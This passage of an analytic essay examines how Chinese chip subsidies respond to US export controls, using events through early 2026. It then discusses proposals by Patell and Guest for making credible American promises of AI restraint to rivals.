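China's recent support for its chip industry follows American export controls more closely than American subsidies. The United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules several times, including in December 2024. China registered its national AI fund on 17 January 2025, four days before Stargate was announced, so the fund was not a response to Stargate.

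The Bank of China announced a five-year, 1 trillion yuan programme of finance for AI companies two days after the Stargate announcement. The bank is unlikely to have designed the programme in two days, but it may have chosen the date in response to Stargate.

The 2025 electricity discounts for data centres that use Chinese chips are more clearly a response to American export controls. The controls had made Beijing want to end its dependence on Nvidia, so it discouraged Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips. The *Financial Times* reported that the companies then complained about the cost of running Chinese chips, and the discounts covered part of that cost. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 economic plan also call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

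Some of this support would have come without the controls. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the 2022 controls.

A rough test came in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. If China subsidised its own chips only because it could not buy American ones, it should have become less interested in doing so. But that same week Bloomberg reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in new incentives for chipmakers, and in January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had orders to keep the H200 out for the time being. China had already lost its supply of American chips once, so it had good reason to keep building its own even after the US eased its restrictions.

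Richardson's equations do not describe this kind of response well, because China was reacting to its dependence on the United States rather than to the size of an American budget. An American export control could therefore increase Chinese subsidies more than an American subsidy would.

### Signals of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They mainly want to prevent a war, but they note that fear of this threat might also push governments to develop AI recklessly to keep up. A believable promise would lower *k* and *l* in Richardson's equations. If both fell by half in the earlier example, each country's spending would settle at $13.3 billion a year instead of $20 billion.

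Such a promise is hard to make believable. A statement costs nothing, and even an expensive gesture may prove little. Suppose that dominating its rivals would be worth $2 trillion to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. Either might pay $100 billion for a gesture that prevented an attack, so a rival couldn't tell from the payment which kind of government it faced.

A more promising option is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word, but the deposit would have to be worth more than the $2 trillion. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. Patell and Guest accept that no American government is likely to agree to this today.

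They also propose more modest steps. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action. But such rules would reassure rivals only if they believed the rules would survive a change of president or a large increase in American power. A guarantee that American AI lacked certain dangerous abilities would be stronger, but rivals could trust it only if they could rule out secret data centres.

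Reassuring rivals is more likely to work if they are unsure that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or that the United States would want to use it against them. A little reassurance might then be enough, and it would need to last only until they caught up. But some signals could backfire. For example, new Pentagon rules on AI weapons might make a rival suspect that the United States had made a breakthrough, and spend more in response.

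Promises about the use of force also would not address the fears behind several of these episodes. In 1983, Congress feared losing an industry to Japan's Fifth Generation project, not a Japanese attack, and Japan's offer to share the project's results did not reassure it. China subsidizes chips largely because it fears losing its supply. To reduce those subsidies, Washington would have to credibly promise to keep selling chips to China, and China's reaction to the H200 suggests that would be hard.
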